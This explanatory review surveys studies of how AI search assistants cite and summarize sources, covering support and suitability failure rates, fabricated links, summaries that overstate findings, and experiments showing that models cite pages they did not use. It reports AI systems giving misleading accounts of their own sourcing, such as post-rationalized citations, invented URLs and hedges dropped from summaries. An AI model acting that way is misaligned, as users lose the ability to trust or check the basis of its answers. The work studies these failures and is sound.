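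Seo and colleagues describe the 30.6 percent as citations that "distort their sources", but the figure leaves out some distortions. A further 7.1 percent of citations overstated what the page said, for example by dropping a "may", and in 1.1 percent the page said the opposite. They did not count either group as failures, because a reader who opened the page would at least find the claim discussed there. Counting both groups, 38.8 percent of citations lacked full support.

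The failure rate for suitability was 27.1 percent. It was 38 percent for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21 percent for other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29 percent of all citations, company websites 21 percent, and official institutions and research papers together 26 percent. The purpose test had the lowest failure rate, at 5.1 percent.

The overlaps that Seo and colleagues report imply that about 49 percent of citations passed both the support and suitability tests. Whether a citation failed one test was almost unrelated to whether it failed the other.

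### Good sources or accurate citations

Among the ten models, the ones that did well on support tended to do badly on suitability.

| Provider | Failed on support | Failed on suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official institutions and 5 percent from blogs. Anthropic's two models took about 12 percent from official institutions and about a third from blogs. Asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a passage from a fitness app's blog almost word for word. The blog fully supported the answer, but the citation got the lowest possible score for suitability.

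Asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every one of their citations had support. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and at least 80 percent of their citations failed on support. A user comparing only the answers could not have told them apart. (This example also runs against the general pattern, since the models with the best support had the best sources too.)

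The trade-off between support and suitability may be smaller than it looks, because the judge may not have been given the same kind of text for every provider. For Anthropic's models, Seo and colleagues list the field "cited_text" as the unit they extracted. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, that field holds up to 150 characters of the cited page, not of Claude's answer. In the guide's example, Claude writes that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey, Michigan, but the field holds only the start of a Wikipedia article, with Shannon's dates and no mention of Petoskey. If the judge received this field, it was partly comparing web pages with themselves and would have missed a mistake about Petoskey.

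For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the judge received the two sentences before each citation marker. The earlier sentence may have been based on another page, so the judge could have failed a citation for not supporting a sentence it was never meant to support. But these differences can't explain the whole pattern, because it remains when the two Claude models are left out, and Perplexity's reasoning model failed on support only 18 percent of the time under the two-sentence method. The evidence for a trade-off is fairly good, but Anthropic's lead on support is doubtful.

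Seo and colleagues also report that the provider explains 88 to 96 percent of the variance in the ten models' average scores for citation quality. The averages differed mostly between companies and little between models from the same company. Individual citations vary far more than these averages. Which model wrote the answer accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in support scores and 4 percent of the variation in suitability scores, so a company's name is weak evidence about any one link.

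Models from the same company usually share a search system, which could explain why they cite similar kinds of pages. Perplexity's two models failed on suitability at almost the same rate (30 and 31 percent), but the one that reasons before answering failed on support about half as often as the other. This suggests that the search system largely determines which pages a model sees, while the model has more influence over how accurately it reports them. But reasoning made no such difference to xAI's models. The researchers caution that they could not separate the effects of searching from those of writing, because the companies' search systems are closed to outsiders.

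### How far to rely on CITETRACE's rates

Three people checked 200 of the judge's decisions on each test. On support, the judge's agreement with their majority verdict was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the judge was a single small model, and Seo and colleagues accept that a different judge might produce different rates. They are more confident in the comparisons between models.

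One of their examples shows how the judge could be too strict. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest score for support because the page doesn't contain that number. But it does give estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which works out to 99.4 percent surviving. GPT-5 should have said that it had calculated the percentage, but a reader could confirm the claim from the page.

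In another case, Grok correctly described the structure of an image-recognition program but linked to a tutorial that didn't contain those details. Nobody knows how many of the 30.6 percent are cases like this, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the answers were false.

Forums and blogs often block automated visitors, so Seo and colleagues could not download 68 percent of forum pages and 55 percent of social media and blog pages, but only 20 percent of news pages. The researchers argue that the true failure rates are higher than the ones they report, because forums and blogs score badly on medicine and law. But they also failed to read PDF files, which often hold research papers and official reports, and they acknowledge that leaving those out makes the sources look worse than they were. Their program also kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so it could have missed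 a claim near the end of a long one. Because these problems bias the results in opposite directions, it seems safer to treat the reported rates as rough estimates than as minimums.

The suitability test rates the kind of publisher, not the page. A pharmacologist's personal blog about statins would score 1 out of 5, and so would an anonymous post recommending vinegar instead of statins. The kind of publisher is a reasonable guide for a layperson who can't tell the two apart, but the test will sometimes reject a source that an expert would accept.

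Seo and colleagues give two figures for the share of users who meet a bad citation, "up to 96%" in one place and "up to 90%" in another. Their results for individual models support the higher figure, but those results describe answers, not users. The share of answers with at least one citation that failed any of the three tests ranged from 71.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. They did not study users, whose chance of meeting a bad citation also depends on how many questions they ask.

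The more citations an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one fails. Only 13 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations pointed to a page that didn't support the claim, but its answers averaged nearly 13 citations, and 63 percent of them contained at least one such failure. The 13 percent is the relevant figure for a reader who relies on one sentence of an answer, but someone who pastes the whole answer into a report should use the 63 percent.

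### Medical answers and news excerpts

An audit of medical answers shows the same difference between individual statements and whole answers. Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program that uses a language model to split medical answers into separate statements and compare each one with the cited pages. Seo and colleagues cite its finding that up to 90 percent of medical answers lacked full support. GPT-4o with web search, one of the systems tested, did considerably better. About 30 percent of its individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

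In a narrower test in March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Together, the tools got more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

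This is strong evidence that those tools were bad at tracing a quotation to its publisher, which matters to anyone who uses an assistant to find out who said something. It is weak evidence about ordinary answers, because an assistant that starts from a search result already has the page's address, while these tools had to find the source from a passage.

### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often AI assistants link to pages that don't exist. They tested the links in answers to 100 research questions by eight models with web search and two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. When a link didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the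 page had once existed; otherwise, they classified the link as fabricated.

By this test, 3 to 13 percent of each system's links were fabricated. The test wrongly counts a link as fabricated if the real page has gone offline and the archive never saved it, and it misses invented addresses that happen to lead somewhere. A working link may also lead to a page with no information about the claim.

The two research agents fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the ordinary search models. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and fabricated 13.3 percent of its own, while OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models had. The agents' higher combined rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so a typical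 report contained about 15 fabricated links, and few readers would open enough links to notice.

When links from four of OpenAI's search models failed to load, the archive never had a copy of the page. If the models had copied the addresses from search results, some of the dead links should have pointed to real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues think the models may have made up the addresses, though they couldn't look inside the systems to confirm it.

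They also tested three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, on expert questions from 32 fields, this time counting every link that failed to load, whether or not the page had once existed. The failure rate was 5.4 percent in business and 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most, from 4 percent in mathematics to 17 percent in health care and medicine, so a user who had tested it only on mathematics would have underestimated how often its medical links failed.

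### Why the rates differ so much

The audits mostly measured different things.

| Audit | Systems tested | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, early 2023 | A sentence without full support, including one with no link | 48.5% |
| EBU | Four free assistants, mid-2025 | An answer with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 | A dead link with no archived copy | 3–13% |
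| Seo and colleagues | Ten models, spring 2026 | A citation whose page doesn't make the claim | 30.6% |

Counting answers instead of sentences can multiply an audit's failure rate several times. Suppose an assistant writes ten-sentence answers, and each sentence independently has a 90 percent chance of being fully supported. An auditor would report a failure rate of 10 percent when counting sentences, but 65 percent when counting answers with any sentence that isn't fully supported. So the fall from 48.5 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent in the later audits doesn't show that assistants improved by a third. The BBC's repeated test is better evidence of improvement, because the BBC used similar questions and criteria both times and tested the same four brands.

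The results also depend on the questions asked. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which companies try to influence readers, which probably raised the share of poor sources. Their questions had also been public for months or years, so the models may have learned many of the answers in training and needed the cited pages less. The EBU asked about current events, where a model's training is least useful.

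Even the rankings change from one audit to another. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing in the news study, and ChatGPT did much better. In CITETRACE, Google's models did better on support than OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest dead links of the three models they tested on expert questions, while Seo and colleagues found that Google's newer models had the most unreachable links, at 14 to 16 percent. The auditors tested different versions in different ways, some through free apps and others through interfaces sold to developers. Someone who chooses an assistant because it came first in one of these audits has little reason to expect the same result on their own questions.

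All the models in these audits now have successors. CITETRACE, the most recent audit, covers two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are still available, but Anthropic now also offers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among others. The search tool has also changed. Seo and colleagues used a version that puts every search result into the model's input. In newer versions, Claude can write a short program that filters the results first and keeps only what seems relevant. This could improve support by removing distractions, or harm it by removing a caveat before the model has read it. None of the audits so far has tested the effect of this filtering.

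## Comparisons of summaries with their originals

The CITETRACE audit found that an answer can match its source in outline and still claim more than the source does. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the answer's wording with the original's, claim by claim.

It can be very common for a quotation to support only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent. Often the model had quoted too little. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better passages, the share with full support rose to 85 percent. A reader who saw only the model's quotations could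 not have told whether a partly supported claim was backed elsewhere in the guideline or went beyond it.

### What to look for

The simplest change is a dropped hedge. Suppose a page says "Early results suggest that the tablet may ease migraines" and the summary says "The tablet eases migraines." *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had mentioned chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote the sentence to say the disease was the cause, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too soon.

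A summary can also state a finding about one group as if it held for everyone. In one experiment, disinformation damaged the participants' beliefs about climate change. ChatGPT wrote in its summary that disinformation undermines "individuals' beliefs in climate change".

Changing the tense can have a similar effect. "Drinking coffee did not cause more irregular heartbeats" describes what happened in a trial, while "coffee does not cause more irregular heartbeats" is a general claim that includes readers who drink coffee.

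A summary can present an opinion as fact by leaving out who held it. In an invented example, a local paper reports, "The council leader, Ruth Hale, called the new bus plan a waste of money," and the summary says, "The new bus plan wastes money." A milder error is to keep an attribution but widen it, say to "critics agree". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries, and one item is whether a claim has shifted from a particular person or study to a broader consensus.

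Finally, a summary can merge sources that disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, uses a hypothetical example in which one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500. A model that averaged them would report 8,250, a number that neither source gave.

### 4,900 summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries with their originals. Four GPT models, three Claude models, two LLaMA models and DeepSeek summarized 200 abstracts from leading journals, and some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles.

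Researchers marked a text as making a broad claim if it contained a generic, reported a result in the present tense, or made a recommendation. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no word like "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Overall, the odds of a broad claim were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the original abstracts.

Results varied greatly by model. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 made a broad claim. The table shows how many summaries of the abstracts made one, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

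| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more common in summaries from every model tested that way except Claude. Across the study, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, though the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether naming the error made it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. Another possible reason is that the instruction didn't tell the models what to avoid, since a model can broaden a claim without writing anything obviously inaccurate.

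None of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. That is limited reassurance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts did.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that experts write for doctors. The human summaries were about as restrained as the articles. Compared with the human summaries, those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but when an event is common, the ratio of odds is larger than the ratio of probabilities. In the table, for example, ChatGPT-4o has more than seven times the odds of the original abstracts but only about three times as many broad claims (65 against 20). *Journal Watch* is also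 a demanding comparison. University press offices, which have reasons to hype a finding, might do no better than the models.

The study didn't test whether the broader claims were true, and some of the changes it counted are slight. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated", but it kept the restriction to adults with obesity and attributed the conclusion to the surgery study. This would mislead few readers. The change was more serious in a summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. According to the abstract, two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 made the much stronger claim that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

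### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly overgeneralized more than older ones, but all the models they tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on current ones. The closest work is by Belem and colleagues, who asked models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge which version sounded more certain.

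| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

So size and recency haven't removed the problem, but it doesn't always run in the same direction. Claude's good record from 2025 didn't carry over either, since the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75 percent of the findings. Newspaper style invites strong verbs, which may explain some of this. Yet by the same judge, the news sentences that people had actually written about these findings changed the certainty in only 24 percent of cases. (Certainty is hard to judge. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly, and the model matched their average opinion better than a typical rater did.)

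A test on 500 academic abstracts was closer to ordinary summarizing. Five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims that could be matched to the original. They raised the certainty three to eleven times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked this part of their method against human judgments.

Their results on instructions are more encouraging than Peters and Chin-Yee's. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of newspaper rewrites that changed certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. Users who name what they want preserved may therefore get better results than users who ask for accuracy in general, although many errors remain.

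The two studies differ on the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At temperature zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion. Both may be right, since they measured different things, but relying on the setting to make summaries more accurate would be unwise.

Repeated rewriting can inflate certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after paraphrasing its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. When an assistant summarizes a page that another model has already rewritten, it may add to any overstatement that model introduced.

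A summary can read smoothly without being faithful to its original. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The judges ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 percent of pairings, depending on the model and the material. They found the human summaries more faithful and informative, but thought GPT's and Claude's were more coherent.

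Lay readers may interpret a generic too broadly even when a model copies it exactly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that laypeople took generic scientific conclusions to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The team also asked which wording best reports a significant finding of medium size. Only 6 percent of people chose the generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment"), and 64 percent chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time.

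### Answers from search engines

Those experiments gave each model a text to rewrite. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead studied answers that draw on several web pages. The study ran 11,000 real Google queries on 11 topics through GPT-4o mini (with and without web search), Google's AI Overviews, ordinary Google Search, and Perplexity's search with a Grok model.

Huang and colleagues measured assertiveness by dividing the frequency of words like "always" by that of words like "perhaps". The ratio was 0.39 for GPT-4o mini without search, and 0.49 both for the same model with search and for AI Overviews. Both kinds of words were rarer with search, but the tentative ones declined more. This shows that searching makes an answer sound surer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers are less hedged than their sources warrant, but the study can't establish that, because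 it compared answers with and without search and didn't count the hedges in the cited pages. Some hedges may no longer be needed after a search, for example when it finds the opening date of a bridge.

Another part of the study did compare answers with their sources. For 1,100 queries per system, the researchers split each answer into single statements, estimated how well each cited page supported them, and compared each page's score with the average for all pages cited in that answer. Wikipedia was over-represented by 3 percentage points in GPT's answers and 5 in Google's. Government pages were under-represented by about 4 points in both. In Google's answers, pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below average, and forums and social media scored 22 points below.

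Much of the apparent advantage of long pages over short ones came from the scoring method. The researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that might match. When they averaged over passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost vanished. Forum posts are often short, so the scoring method may also explain part of the 22-point gap.

Google's AI Overviews cited Reddit in 7 percent of queries and Quora in 8 percent. Those citations suggest that ordinary people's experience informed the answers, but the text mostly matched other pages. The overviews also cited more pages than GPT did (an average of 5.0 against 2.7 in this sample), but the typical page supported less of the answer. If these findings are even partly right, the list of links under an overview gives a misleading picture of the answer above it. A reader who counts links will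 tend to overestimate how many sources support a statement. Leaving a forum post out of the answer may be good judgment, and Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### When the sources disagree

Sources on the same question often conflict, and a model that summarizes them in one paragraph has to decide how to handle the conflict. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this with film reviews. For about 40 percent of the films, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one point, such as the script or the pacing. GPT-5 and one mid-sized Qwen model handled the conflicts reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves. Other models did much worse with the same method, so a user can't assume that an assistant will report a dispute just because its sources contain one.

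Film reviews are an easy test of summaries, because "critics were divided on the pacing" is accurate and loses little. On a medical question, readers need to know who holds which view. The FDA and Greenblatt, for example, disagree about atorvastatin and grapefruit juice. The summary "Experts say atorvastatin carries a moderate risk" would attribute to both a compromise that neither has expressed.

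Instructions seem to help here as well. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, a model prompted to preserve conflict wrote more neutral summaries and attributed claims better. According to the study, however, a model that reports two sides may also create false balance by giving pseudohistory the same standing as scholarship.

### How far a source's authority extends

A source's authority covers only the claim it made, as strongly as it made it. If a health agency says that a tablet "may ease" migraines and an assistant reports that it "eases" them, a reader can rely on the agency only for "may ease". The assistant is the only source for the stronger claim, which the agency's evidence doesn't support even on the inheritance view.

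Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a finding without its limiting conditions is a different finding, not a weaker one. They say that how much a summary can safely omit depends on the reader's question. A researcher deciding which papers to read may need only the direction of the dulaglutide result, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs the dose, the duration and the patients' ages. They worry most about summaries made for the first purpose and later used for the second, though they admit that nobody has yet traced this happening. They also raise the fair objection that many people would otherwise read nothing, and an overstated summary may be better than that.

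Understating a source's claim misuses the source's authority less than overstating it does. If an agency says that a drug causes muscle damage and the assistant writes that it may, the agency's evidence still supports the weaker sentence. But a patient might then ignore a warning that deserved attention.

Iizuka suggests adjusting for an assistant's known habits, which can help a reader when a summary leaves out hedges or refers to too broad a group. It doesn't help with "the new bus plan wastes money", because nothing in that sentence indicates that it was Ruth Hale's opinion.

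## Experiments on models: did the cited page produce the answer?

An assistant's answer can match the page it cites perfectly even if the assistant never used that page. If it says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and links to a page that agrees, it may have answered from memory and picked the page afterward. Comparing the answer with the page can't show whether the assistant used it, so researchers change what the model reads and check whether its answer or citations change.

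The Berlin example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024). They were the first to measure the problem, which they call post-rationalization. They argue that if a model relied on a page, changing the relevant fact on that page should change the answer, or at least make the model draw on something else, and adding an irrelevant page should not change the citations. They tested the second prediction, and a later study tested the first.

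### Planting words on an irrelevant page

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of the passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the others, and asked again. This time the model cited three passages for the name, including the one about Nixon's speech.

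The model cited a passage containing the planted words 12 percent of the time when the passage had been fetched for an unrelated question. The figure was 57 percent when the words were in a passage the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

The abstract reports this as "up to 57%" of citations being post-rationalized, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited in the condition most likely to produce a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that came from model memory. It also excludes cases where the second answer no longer contained the phrase. Including those cases, the model cited 273 of the 702 passages planted this way for the phrase, or 39 percent. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Weathers's name in a good passage and then cited every passage that contained it.

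In a fuller version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the researchers checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers. Given only the planted passage, the model still produced the original phrase in 14 to 21 percent of cases, though the researchers had expected almost none. The planted words may have hinted at the answer, so some citations counted as unfaithful could have been fair.

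Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Its citations switched to the text with the planted words 14 and 15 percent of the time on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9 percent on a third, and 3 percent on questions about other web text.

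Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same passages without the planted words as a control. In one version of the test, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the planted words, it cited those passages 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages it already cited. The 79 to 90 percent rate therefore doesn't show that the planted words attracted the citations.

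They then tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. The result is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

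Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of the planting test. Once the words are on the page, a model told to answer only from the passages may cite that page in an attempt to follow the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits.

### Changing the fact on every page

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether the answer depends on the pages at all. In an invented example of the method, someone asks when a famous bridge opened, and the model has five passages to answer from.

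1. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1934, and cites passage 2.
2. A program replaces "1934" throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false year such as 1961.
3. The model gets the same question again, with the edited passages.
4. If it now answers 1961, it took the year from the passages. If it still answers 1934, it used its memory, because 1934 no longer appears anywhere in its input.

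The researchers drop a case if the question contains the year or the second answer gives neither year. If a model repeats 1934 and cites passage 2, the page it links to gives 1961.

Qwen2.5-7B did much the same with a real question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. It dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the researchers had changed 1977 to 1952 throughout the passages. But when asked about the first iPhone, it followed the edited passages and wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

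Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each of six open models. Between 417 and 498 answers per model gave a clear result.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Answered from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Page-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
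| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Among the Qwen models the rate rises with size, probably because larger models have memorized more, though the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, it still gave that value 13 percent of the time after the edit, compared with 3 percent when it couldn't. Other factors also affect the rate, since Llama's was almost twice that of the Qwen model nearest to it in size. Models usually followed the edited passages even when they could produce the original value without them, as Qwen2.5-7B did in 191 of 220 such cases.

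The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four added citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the page, so a link is almost no evidence that the model used the page.

Automatic support checkers, which use natural language inference, also couldn't reliably tell memory answers from page-based ones. A useful checker would usually score a randomly chosen memory answer lower than a randomly chosen page-based one. The main checker did so between 45 and 55 percent of the time, depending on the model, which is no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better.

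Abbas and colleagues say that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer, but this can't explain the result, because the researchers ran the checkers on the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory answers cited a passage containing the value it gave, while nearly all the cited page-based answers did. A perfect support checker would have separated the two groups easily, so the failure of these checkers to notice a wrong date is a weakness in the checkers themselves. The explanation is still a good reason to expect support checks to miss memory answers in ordinary use. If the page and the answer both say 1934, the checker has no mismatch to find, wherever the model got the year.

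### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend heavily on how far the false year is from the true one. By default, the researchers moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When they moved them by only two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 13.3 to 8.5 percent. Moving dates by more than a century raised the rates to 16 and 18 percent. A model that won't accept that a steel suspension bridge opened in 1790 may have read the page and sensibly rejected the date. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures this resistance, and they consider the smallest change the fairest version.

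In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value from the edited passages, gave the true one, and said that the source looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the passages' date of 2029 but added that the dates seemed "unusually high". The researchers count these answers as page-based. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 percent. Such an answer is arguably the best one for a reader, since it reports the source and gives a reason to doubt it.

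Small details of the method also affect the measured rate. At first the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. Showing the model four worked examples before the question, instead of the default two, raised it to 12.6 percent.

All six models are small compared with the assistants people use, and the test works only on answers that contain a date or another number. The trend among the Qwen models suggests that bigger models might answer from memory more often, but they might also be better at following their pages, and the study doesn't show which.

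### Why the two tests can't be compared

Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent and Abbas and colleagues' 1.2 to 15.7 percent measure different failures, so the lower figures don't show that the problem has shrunk. Wallat and colleagues' planting test measures how often a citation changes when it shouldn't, while Abbas and colleagues' substitution test measures how often an answer fails to change when it should. A model can have either failure without the other. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may well have learned the actor's name from the right article before citing the wrong one. In the *Smokey and the Bandit* case, nobody had planted anything to attract the citations.

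Researchers have run both the planting and substitution tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The results were 3 to 15 percent for planting and 8 percent for substitution, but they are similar only by coincidence. The 57 percent figure also comes from a model about seven times the size of the largest one in the substitution test, under a condition designed to provoke the error.

Neither test measures how often the model ordinarily cites a page without using it. Before the edit, 1934 was in both the passages and the model's memory, and both may have contributed to the answer. The substitution test shows only which one determines the answer when they differ.

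### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest rate in the substitution test. They asked it each question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", twice, once with a document stating that Kampala is the capital and once with an irrelevant document. Using a technique called activation patching, they then copied the model's internal activity at a single point from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket after its answer.

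The experiments found no single part of the model that decides whether to cite. Many parts contribute, and the decision is easier to disrupt than to produce. Corrupting one component in the middle of the network could remove more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, while restoring one typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent.

The model seems to start by matching the name "Uganda" in the question to the same name in the document. Copying the internal activity at that one word between runs was enough to turn the citation on or off, even though the question was worded identically in both. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, we would expect its activity at the word "Kampala" to matter most, but that activity wasn't among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may choose its citations through a separate process that runs alongside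 the one that writes the answer.

The researchers' attempts to control the process are consistent with this. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers, while weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions with several documents, however, strengthening the same parts also made the answers more accurate, so citing and answering may not be fully separate. The main experiments used one small model and one document at a time, and the researchers didn't trace how the model arrives at its answers. Still, name matching would help explain why a planted "Carl Weathers" could lead to a citation of Nixon's speech.

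A page can also influence a model without determining its answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave small models a prompt that named a soccer player's old club, along with a current Wikipedia page that named the new one. They estimated which club the model favored at each layer. When Qwen3-8B wrongly gave the old club, it had usually favored the new one in earlier layers and switched only in the final ones. The prompt itself named the old club, so the model's memory wasn't the only support for that answer. Causal faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, although the definition makes it sound yes-or-no.

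### If the page agrees, does it matter?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate a sentence from sources that contributed to it. A page that corroborates a sentence does so no matter which model wrote it. On this view, a user who opens the FDA's page and finds the warning about simvastatin can believe it on the agency's word, however the model came to choose that link.

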